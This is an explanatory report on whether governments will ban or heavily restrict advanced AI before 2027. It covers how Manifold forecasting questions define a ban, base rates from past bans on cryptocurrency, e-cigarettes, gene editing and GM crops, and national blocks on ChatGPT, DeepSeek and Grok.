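# Will governments restrict or ban advanced AI before 2027? Past bans, warning signs and opposing pressures

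## What would count as a ban or a heavy restriction

Governments have so far regulated artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by imposing duties on companies, which may offer a system provided that they test it, document it or report accidents. A ban is a binding legal prohibition on developing, deploying or using a technology. A heavy restriction falls short of a ban but, unlike these duties, in effect prevents widespread use. Forecasters have been asking whether any government will ban or heavily restrict the most capable AI before 1 January 2027, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines these terms.

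### Advanced AI systems and who builds them

An advanced AI system, or frontier model, is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, program and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI did a single job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. The model, such as GPT-5, is a trained network whose connection strengths (its "weights") developers adjust until its output improves. The system, such as ChatGPT, is what a customer uses, and it combines one or more models with a chat window, filters against harmful content, web access and other features. A government that blocks ChatGPT therefore does not necessarily restrict GPT-5, which other companies can build into their own products.

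To make a model, developers collect and clean data from across the internet, then "pre-train" the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it with further training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (Kimi).

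A law about "the most advanced models" needs a test for which models those are, and the European Union's AI Act has two. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a cutoff called a compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A model above either threshold faces extra scrutiny but remains legal.

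Thresholds also become outdated as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would therefore take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest.

### Where a government can intervene

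Curl and Rozenshtein identify seven groups that a government could regulate, from chip designers to end users. The most important points for a ban are chips, training, release, access and use.

The AI supply chain is most concentrated in chips. Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the leading factories use. A government with power over one of these companies can slow everyone who depends on its products, but it cannot choose whom it slows. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that chip limits constrain medical research and climate modelling just as much as weapons work.

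Large training runs need power-hungry data centres, some of them visible from satellites. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a training ban in which states would prohibit training above a compute threshold and gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold easier to evade, and check on one another. People could still use existing models, so a government could halt AI progress without taking any product off the market.

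Access to a model depends on whether its developer releases it as open-weight or closed. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer or the cloud company that rents out the servers can switch off a closed model, which Curl and Rozenshtein compare to a bank freezing an account. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model in this way. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem.

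Use is the hardest stage to police, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats the capacities to restrict training, later refinement and use as separate. A training ban would not stop people from running a dangerous model that already exists.

Closed models are the most exposed to a ban or heavy restriction before the end of 2026. An order to a handful of companies could end public access to them almost at once, while controls on chips or training would take far longer to affect users, if they ever did.

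### A ladder of measures

The measures open to a government run, roughly, from mild to severe:

1. **Use-specific prohibition.** The government forbids one application and leaves the underlying model alone. The EU's prohibition on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities is of this kind.
2. **Block on one product.** A regulator makes a single chatbot unavailable in the country, and its rivals stay on sale.
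3. **Licensing.** Nobody may train or release a model above some line without permission. Curl and Rozenshtein liken this to the rules for aircraft and nuclear power. Pre-release review, in which a government tests a model before the public can use it, turns into licensing once the government can refuse.
4. **Forced withdrawal.** The government makes a company take back something it has already built. EU law distinguishes a "withdrawal", which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from a "recall", which can disable it for those who already have it.
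5. **Moratorium.** This is a ban meant to be temporary, lasting until a date or until a condition is met. The writer of a longer-dated question on Manifold, a forecasting site, asks for a halt above a set threshold with serious enforcement, and does not accept voluntary guidelines.
6. **Permanent ban.** The prohibition has no end date, and only a new law or a court can lift it.

The order of the ladder is approximate. A licensing system is effectively a ban if the regulator never grants a licence, and a two-week moratorium may disrupt users less than the recall of a product they depend on. Heavy restriction is therefore defined by its effect and has no rung of its own. Whether a measure from the middle of the ladder qualifies depends on how many models it covers and how officials apply it.

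### Two forecasting questions

Manifold's users bet play money on how questions will turn out. The person who writes a question normally also settles it, so the result can depend on how that one person reads ambiguous wording.

The broader of the two questions is Manifold's *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict the use of advanced AI systems* (the "restriction question"). An official government announcement counts, even without a statute. Under the question's criteria, a government bans advanced AI if it forbids people to use or deploy it. Heavy restrictions are rules that in practice keep the technology from wide commercial use, such as mandatory licensing "with severe limitations", operational bans in key sectors, and restrictions that force developers to substantially modify or disable systems.

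Later, under the heading "Considerations", the same writer states that regulatory requirements and licensing schemes do not count as a ban or a heavy restriction. Taken literally, this contradicts the examples, because licensing with severe limitations is a licensing scheme and an order to disable a model is a regulatory requirement.

The more sensible reading is that ordinary licensing does not count, but licensing tight enough to prevent widespread use does. The text has some evidence for this. The closing sentence also rules out all restrictions on specific applications, although the formal criteria make an exception for those that in effect prevent broad use. So the closing sentence looks like a loose summary that leaves out the exceptions. Still, anyone who wants to settle the question strictly can cite it, along with the remark beside it that a country would need to take "an unusually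 restrictive stance".

Sector-specific restrictions raise a similar problem. Operational bans in key sectors are among the examples of heavy restriction, yet restrictions limited to specific sectors do not count unless they amount to a de facto ban on the technology. One can reconcile the two passages by judging restrictions by their overall effect, but neither passage specifies how many sectors, or which ones, would be enough.

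The sentence "Restrictions on imports, exports, or access to AI chips do not count" can be read in two ways. If "AI chips" applies to all three nouns, the sentence excludes only restrictions on hardware. If it applies only to "access", the sentence also excludes any restriction on imports or exports, including a limit on exporting a model. Strict grammar favours the second reading, because we say "access to chips" but "imports of chips". The context favours the first, because chips have been the main object of US export controls in AI since 2022, and a writer who meant to exclude all trade measures would be unlikely to put them in a phrase about chips. The difference has mattered in practice since June 2026, when the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models.

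The restriction question also has no minimum number of models or duration. Its phrase "the use of advanced AI systems" suggests something wider than one company's product, but the criteria leave this unclear. They also leave unclear whether a restriction would count if a government blocked access for foreigners but not for its own citizens.

Other question writers have closed these gaps in different ways. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, which a user opened after the June order, excludes controls on chips and computing power and counts an order against a model even if the government later rescinds it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* lists model weights, computing resources and cloud access as separate objects of control. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict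 access to an OpenAI or xAI model* counts only legal requirements, not a company's decision to hold back a model at an official's informal request. Manifold's *Will generative artificial intelligence be banned in at least one G7 country* counts a ban on even one public chatbot. The person who settles the restriction question does not have to follow any of these wordings.

The narrower question is Manifold's *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027?*, which this report calls the "enacted-law question". For it to resolve yes, a country must enact a binding law that explicitly bans the development, deployment or use of advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models comparable to GPT-4. Licensing, sector rules and compliance deadlines do not count. The ban must cover the whole country or "a substantial portion of its territory". Under the plain wording, a law enacted in December 2026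 would count even if it took effect later.

The enacted-law question is stricter in form than the restriction question, but it covers a wider subject because it includes development. If a parliament passed Barnett's training ban and left existing models in use, the ban would be a strong candidate under the enacted-law question but a weak one under the restriction question, which concerns use and deployment. An executive order disabling every frontier model overnight would be a strong candidate under the restriction question but a weak one under the enacted-law question.

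A law against superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields, is harder to classify because it might not affect any model now on sale. One trader on the Manifold page assumes that the enacted-law question covers bans on language models "beyond some level of capability", which would include such a law. The trader would also count a ban by a tiny island state, but not a ban on particular companies or products. The question writer's criteria neither confirm nor rule out these assumptions.

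| Measure | Restriction question | Enacted-law question |
|---|---|---|
| Use-specific prohibition | No, unless it prevents broad use | No |
| Block on one product | Doubtful; no minimum number of models | Probably not |
| Licensing | Only with severe limits, and the closing note points to no | No |
| Forced withdrawal | Yes if it prevents widespread use; disputed for one model or an export order | Only if a law explicitly bans advanced AI |
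| Moratorium | Yes if it stops use or deployment; doubtful if it stops only training | Probably yes, if enacted as law |
| Permanent ban | Same as for a moratorium | Yes, if enacted as law |

### Base rate, reference class and hazard rate

After deciding what counts as a ban or heavy restriction, a forecaster still needs a starting probability, which usually comes from history. For example, the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. Hydrologists estimate that chance from the highest flow in each year on record at a river gauge.

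A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are the reference class, and choosing them takes judgement. For example, if a town has paved over much of a valley, rain now runs off faster, so floods from before the paving are a poor guide to future ones. Leaving them out makes the record more relevant but shorter, which makes the estimate less certain.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a 100-year flood, it is 1% a year. If the yearly hazard h stays constant, the chance of at least one flood in t years is 1 − (1 − h)^t. That is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%, over a 30-year mortgage, and about 0.07% over the last 26 days of a year.

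The long-run average often doesn't hold. When the ground is already saturated, much of the next rain runs straight into the streams, so wet ground is a signal, meaning an observable event or condition that makes the outcome more likely. Even where the average holds, events bunch up. On the Embarras River in Illinois, 98 years of records contain "10-year floods" as little as 4 years apart and as much as 28. A flood is not due just because there hasn't been one for a long time, and floods can happen two years in a row.

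## How often governments have banned other new technologies

Nobody keeps a record of how often governments ban new technologies. The nearest thing is a legal survey, which counts the countries that prohibit a particular product or practice. Lawyers, ethicists and health officials have made such counts for cryptocurrency, e-cigarettes and the editing of human embryos, and campaigners have made a rougher one for genetically modified crops. Around a fifth of countries ban cryptocurrency in some form, and the share is similar for e-cigarettes and for growing modified crops. Around seven in ten prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

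### Products already on sale: cryptocurrency and e-cigarettes

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is a digital token whose ownership is recorded by a network of computers with no bank in charge. Atlantic Council's *Cryptocurrency Regulation Tracker* dates the technology to 2008. The Law Library of Congress' *Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World* (2018) covered 130 countries and listed eight with an "absolute" ban, including Algeria, Egypt and Pakistan, and 15 with an "implicit" ban. An implicit ban may, for example, forbid banks to deal in cryptocurrency or outlaw the exchanges where people trade it, according to the Law Library of Congress' *New Report on "Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World" Published* (2021). Bolivia's central bank had prohibited virtual currencies by April 2017, so the first ban came at most nine years after the technology.

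The Law Library of Congress' *Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World* (2021) listed 51 countries with bans as of November 2021, nine absolute and 42 implicit, slightly more than double the 23 listed in 2018. Most of the increase came from wider coverage, since more than 20 of the 51 countries, most of them African, were not in the 2018 survey. ProPakistani, a news site that reprinted the table, wrongly reported that the number had more than quadrupled.

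Some governments also loosened their restrictions between the two surveys. Colombia, Lithuania and Taiwan were on the 2018 list but not the 2021 one, and Bolivia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates had moved from an absolute ban to an implicit one. India is on neither list, although its central bank temporarily stopped banks from supporting crypto transactions. The Supreme Court reversed that measure in March 2020, according to the Bitcoin data site Newhedge. Surveys three years apart can easily miss a short-lived restriction.

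In July 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that 10 of 75 countries had a general ban on cryptocurrency and another 20 had a partial ban. It judged bans "generally ineffective" because cryptocurrency use remains high in the countries that have them. The choice of countries weakens that inference, because the Council studied the G20 members plus the countries where people use cryptocurrency most, and this sample would probably have left out a smaller country whose ban had worked.

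A Chinese firm brought the first e-cigarettes to market in 2004, according to a history in the newspaper Malay Mail (2023). *The ban of eletronic cigarettes in Brazil* notes that Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, banned their sale, import and advertising in August 2009, making Brazil one of the first countries to do so. Anvisa acted without waiting for proof of harm, citing the lack of scientific studies and the possible harm from purified nicotine. The ban was still in force in April 2026, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Main Policies*.

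The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 42 countries, with a combined 2.7 billion inhabitants, that banned e-cigarette sales as of 2024. Another 91 countries regulated e-cigarettes without banning them, and 62 had no rules (Glantz 2025, *New WHO report details progress and problems in global tobacco control*). So even for an addictive product with little political support, governments that acted chose regulation over a ban by about two to one. The number of countries doing either rose from 122 in 2022 to 133 in 2024, according to PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people*.

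Most of these bans last. Of the 34 countries and territories in an older list, Tobacco Watcher's *Countries that block e-cigarettes*, 30 are still among the 47 in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *E-Cigarettes* (2026). Jordan, Malaysia, Panama and Lebanon now allow regulated sales, though Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2023) still listed Lebanon as a banning country. Norway had planned to replace its ban with product-by-product approval from July 2026, but its government was considering whether to keep the ban.

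Countries have used different laws to ban e-cigarettes. India passed a special statute in 2019, and Singapore relied on a provision against imitation tobacco products. Turkey bans imports and requires official approval for domestic production. Because the ministry in charge has never approved a producer, this licensing rule amounts to a prohibition, and Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids counts Turkey as banning sales.

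### Edited embryos, modified crops and nuclear power

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, banned the practice about 20 years before its first use. By 2022 the ban was nearly 25 years old and 29 countries had ratified the convention, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). Scientists developed CRISPR, the tool that made such editing practical, only in 2012–13. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to resist HIV (Foong, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025).

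*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) examined the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibit using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permits it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 23 countries prohibit laboratory research on embryos that nobody intends to implant, 11 explicitly permit it and 56 have no policy on it. Far more governments therefore prohibit using the technique on people than prohibit developing it in the laboratory.

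The figure of 75 overstates the number of legal bans, because the survey counts guidelines as well as legislation. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports a smaller survey of 39 countries, in which 25 had a ban in legislation and four, including China, had one only in guidelines. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), in *Response to Levrier re*, replied to a critic that they had classified the texts of policies and had not tried to predict how a court would apply them. China's guidelines did not stop He. Afterwards the government changed the law and He served three years in prison, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025).

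Heritable human genome editing is still contested, despite the near-consensus against it. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium. They repeated the call in November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports of commercial efforts to normalize the practice. Laboratory methods had improved further by June 2026, when Knoepfler again called for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026). We won't know how well this ban holds until the procedure works well enough for clinics to sell it.

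Farmers have grown genetically modified crops since the mid-1990s, according to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*. Austria banned a modified maize in 1997, soon after the EU had approved it. The Genetic Literacy Project cites a 2013 analysis that found total or partial bans in 26 countries, and a 2015 list by the campaign group Sustainable Pulse of 38 countries that banned cultivation, 28 of them in Europe. These counts are poor because neither comes with the number of countries examined. As a share of the 195 countries in the WHO's e-cigarette count, 38 would be 19%.

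Courts and regional bodies made some of these decisions. The Philippine Court of Appeals banned the cultivation of a genetically modified aubergine before farmers had grown it widely, and in 2015 the EU let its member states decide whether to allow cultivation of such crops, as Fortune (2015) reported. France, Austria and Greece were among those with partial or full restrictions.

Since then several governments have relaxed their rules. China was on the 2013 list, but Feed Strategy's *Global food supply disruptions accelerate GMO adoption* describes a Chinese plan to double the area of modified maize by 2026, and a cautious loosening in Russia. England made it easier to bring some gene-edited plants to market, under regulations in force since November 2025, according to the website Crop GE Regulations. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*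 reports that farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of modified crops in 2025. Dozens of national bans did not stop the technology from spreading in the countries that wanted it.

Some countries turned against nuclear power decades after utilities began building reactors in the 1950s. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany decided in 2011, after Fukushima, to shut its plants. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives both dates. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. An Italian government tried to bring nuclear power back, but voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum.

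| Technology and year of count | Countries with a ban | Countries counted | From first use to first ban | Later reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency, 2018 | 23 (8 absolute, 15 implicit) | 130 | 9 years at most | At least 3 of the 23 off the list by 2021 |
| E-cigarettes, 2024 | 42 | 195 | About 5 years (Brazil) | Jordan, Lebanon, Malaysia, Panama |
| Heritable genome editing, 2020 | 75 (5 with exceptions) | 106 | Ban about 20 years before first use | No country explicitly permitted it |
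| Growing modified crops, 2015 | 38 | No fixed sample | A few years (Austria) | England for some gene-edited plants; Russia in part |
| Nuclear power | Italy and Germany | Two cases, not a survey | About 30 years (Italy) | Italians voted down a return in 2011 |

If 42 of 195 countries banned e-cigarettes within 20 years, the hazard rate is about 1.2% per country per year. For cryptocurrency, 23 of 130 countries in ten years gives about 2%. Both figures ignore bans that countries adopted and then lifted within those periods. The chance that at least one country will impose a ban is much higher, since there are nearly 200 governments, but governments copy one another, so a forecaster can't treat their decisions as independent.

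The frequency of bans also depends on which ones are counted. India's e-cigarette act would qualify under the enacted-law question, but a central bank's notice or a long-standing refusal to approve any producer probably would not. The share of countries that ban cryptocurrency falls from 18% to 6% without the implicit bans, and some of the absolute bans may not rest on a statute either.

### Pauses, treaties and a speed limit

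Some of the best-known cases do not fit a count by country, because scientists or diplomats led them. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year. The moratorium, often cited as a success, was voluntary and lasted only until researchers agreed on how to proceed.

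The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining. Governments had more success with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which they phased out most uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has since joined. Governments thus removed a profitable everyday product that had been on the market for about half a century. But manufacturers could supply substitutes, so households did not have to give up their refrigerators.

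In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the sonic boom. It did so without a new statute, and few people had a reason to fight the ban because no airline yet offered supersonic flights. Concorde first carried paying passengers in 1976. The ban had lasted 52 years when President Trump ordered the agency in June 2025 to repeal it and regulate the noise instead.

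### Valuable technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases where people had strong reasons to pursue a technology but did not. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of them. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from these cases, but warns that the text sounds more confident than its author is.

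The technology with the largest estimated benefit is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the potential benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. No country has done it, and climate scientists and activists have largely prevented even small experiments. Opponents argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that is hard to show without experiments. The taboo on the subject was strong but depended on few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years.

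AI Impacts estimates that countries that held back on nuclear power have lost $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Outright bans such as Italy's account for only part of that loss. In the United States, reactors stayed legal but became uncompetitive, because safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold and engineers, with few plants under construction, had little chance to learn how to build them more cheaply. A government can evidently restrict a technology heavily without announcing that it has done so.

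In a vaccine challenge trial, doctors vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which gives results sooner than waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials for COVID-19 could have saved 100,000 to a million lives and been worth $1–10 trillion. The first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process. The ethics boards that review medical research hindered earlier trials. A board is blamed if it approves a trial that goes wrong but gets little credit if the trial succeeds.

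These sums may be a poor measure of how strong the temptation was, because actors are less tempted by money that would go to other people. AI Impacts cannot tell whether the amount any one actor could have kept was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion, and considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show real resistance to temptation. For example, cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone who breathes it, but the utility cannot charge them for it. Pfizer might have earned little extra by finishing its vaccine two months sooner, because demand was not going away.

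*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes a much wider range of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, "from radiological- and weather weapons to atomic planes". States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was designed but never built. The Tokugawa shoguns suppressed firearms in Japan for 250 years. Maas also includes a case from AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

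Few of these are legal bans. Some are budget decisions, and others resulted from bureaucratic infighting or mistakes. For example, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A forecast about what governments will prohibit should therefore exclude most of the list.

### Cases missing from the lists

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. People remember the weapons that states built and the arms-control treaties that failed. A weapon that a committee rejected in a closed meeting leaves little record, and sometimes none. When historians find such a case, they tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked and that its makers knew this.

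Sometimes, however, that assumption is correct. Maas concedes that people dropped some of the technologies because they thought them unviable, too expensive or redundant, and finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Nuclear-powered aircraft are hard to classify because both cost and danger counted against them. If a government abandons a project that was going to fail anyway, we can't infer whether it would give up a technology that works and sells, as today's AI models do.

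Maas's argument would raise the base rate, but the way researchers collect cases already makes it too high. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group begins by brainstorming, asking around and reading to find technologies that people might have resisted. That is a reasonable way to learn how resistance works, which is the project's purpose, but it selects cases by their outcome and so cannot show how common that outcome is. The table above has the same problem. Every technology in it has a ban somewhere, because nobody surveys the world's laws on uncontroversial technologies such as spreadsheets or barcode scanners.

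The size of this error depends on how many unbanned technologies belong in the comparison. If the five in the table came from a pool of 50, and no government had banned the other 45, the chance that a new technology is banned somewhere would be 10%, not the 100% that the table alone suggests. Nobody has compiled such a pool. Including only technologies that alarmed a large part of the public or the scientific community, as AI has, would narrow it, but the answer would then depend on who judges the alarm. The counts are more useful for estimating how far bans spread, how long they last and what form they take once some governments have begun to ban a technology.

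### What made bans likelier, and how AI compares

Governments have most readily banned technologies that their own citizens did not yet make or use. The Oviedo Convention prohibited heritable gene editing before it had any patients, and bans on supersonic airliners also came before they carried passengers. Where an industry already existed, the bans came mostly from countries that were not part of it. Europe accounts for 28 of the 38 bans on growing genetically modified crops, while the United States, Brazil and Argentina grow them over large areas. China, the largest exporter of e-cigarettes, regulates them without banning them and exempts exports from its rule against flavours.

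A general ban on current AI models would hurt their users and the industry built around them. A ban on superintelligence would take no product away from anyone, much like the 1990s ban on gene-edited babies, although the companies that hope to build it would certainly object. A country without a leading AI developer would give up less through a ban than the United States or China would. It would still lose the use of the technology, but that did not deter the governments that ban cryptocurrency, whose market value has passed $3 trillion according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists.

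Bans also come faster where an official already has the power to impose one. Central banks could act against cryptocurrency and health regulators against e-cigarettes without waiting for a parliament. Few countries have an AI regulator with comparable authority, but governments can use older laws to restrict AI, as the US did with its export-control order of June 2026. Such powers make a sudden restriction more likely but do little to raise the chance of an explicit statute.

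Enforcement is harder for AI than for most of the technologies that governments have banned. Inspectors notice a reactor early in its construction, but according to AI Impacts, a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy in these works stress that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that it has uses throughout the economy. Bans on open-weight models would be hard to enforce, as they are for cryptocurrency, but some governments have banned cryptocurrency anyway. Whether people obey a ban also does not affect a forecasting question about what the law says.

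Scientists' attitudes mattered most while a field was young. A few hundred biologists could agree to pause in 1974, and climate researchers could keep geoengineering off the agenda by declining to work on it. AI Impacts doubts that this would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in it. Several works in Hatz's review note that experts also disagree about the risks. According to Maas, past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Maas judged these features absent or weaker in AI. The point about profitable products has become stronger since then, but public dislike can grow as more people encounter the technology.

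Profit may be the biggest difference between AI and these earlier technologies. AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, and AI Impacts cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign of this. Few investors stood to lose that much when governments held back geoengineering or challenge trials. However, the unusual danger of AI could push governments towards a ban. The risk from nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of power plants, so a country can tolerate a few, but a single very capable AI system might endanger everyone. A government that came to believe this would be unlikely to settle for the partial measures that most countries chose for e-cigarettes.

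## National blocks on single chatbots: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Governments that have blocked public access to a leading chatbot have so far acted against one product at a time, and most outside China have restored access within weeks. Italy blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023. Italy and South Korea acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. More governments have kept chatbots off officials' computers while leaving the public free to use them.

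### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed ChatGPT conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against the company restricting ChatGPT. The restriction would last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante said OpenAI was collecting personal data unlawfully and did not check users' ages.

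The Garante issued the order under Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows a privacy regulator to limit or ban the processing of personal data. The order barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user typed, so OpenAI had little choice but to close the service there. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and that the company then blocked Italian users.

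OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April and soon afterwards asked it to lift the order. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine demands, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April before the service could return. The company had to explain how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people object to that use and have false information about them corrected or deleted. It also had to ask Italian users their age. The other two demands, a plan for stricter age checks and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. None of the demands required OpenAI to retrain the model or limit what it could do.

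OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after closing it. The Garante continued its investigation and fined the company €15 million in November 2024. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, according to ThePrint. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it a year later.

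In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court annulled the decision against OpenAI because it held that Italy's regulator should have handed the case to Ireland's. Under the GDPR, a company with a single base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of that country, and the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

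The ruling makes it harder for one EU country to punish a chatbot company based in another, but a country could still block a chatbot suddenly. The judge noted that the GDPR lets any national regulator take provisional measures it considers urgent.

### DeepSeek: public bans and official bans

DeepSeek's chatbot had millions of downloads within days in January 2025. When the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it how they used personal data, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found the answer entirely unsatisfactory and blocked the service the same day, 30 January (Garante privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

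The Garante relied on the same GDPR article as in 2023, but this time no quick settlement followed. OpenAI had offered to cooperate within days, whereas DeepSeek denied that the regulator had any authority over it. The lawyer D'Ottavio treats the order as final in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, while the privacy blog datenschutz notizen describes it as valid until the Garante has investigated. On either reading, it has no fixed end date.

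South Korea's privacy regulator took a milder approach, recommending that DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app. DeepSeek did so in mid-February 2025 and resumed downloads in late April after revising its privacy policy. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026) counts this as a nationwide ban, which overstates a ten-week pause in new downloads.

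Surfshark, which sells privacy software, found that the other governments on its DeepSeek list (Australia, Taiwan, Belgium, Czechia, the Netherlands, Canada and several US states) had restricted only official systems or devices. Within the US federal government, individual agencies acted first. The Department of Agriculture blocked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 and the Transportation Department two days later, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. By the time of that report, the Agriculture Department had recorded only one attempt to reach the chatbot, so the block had little effect on its staff.

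The Department of Homeland Security extended the ban to all US civilian agencies with an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public on 19 October. It issued the order under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), agencies must remove DeepSeek at once unless they obtain an exception, and the department will review the order every year. The stated fear is that Chinese authorities could obtain what American officials type into the chatbot. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. An agency therefore can't avoid the order by buying the same model from an American supplier.

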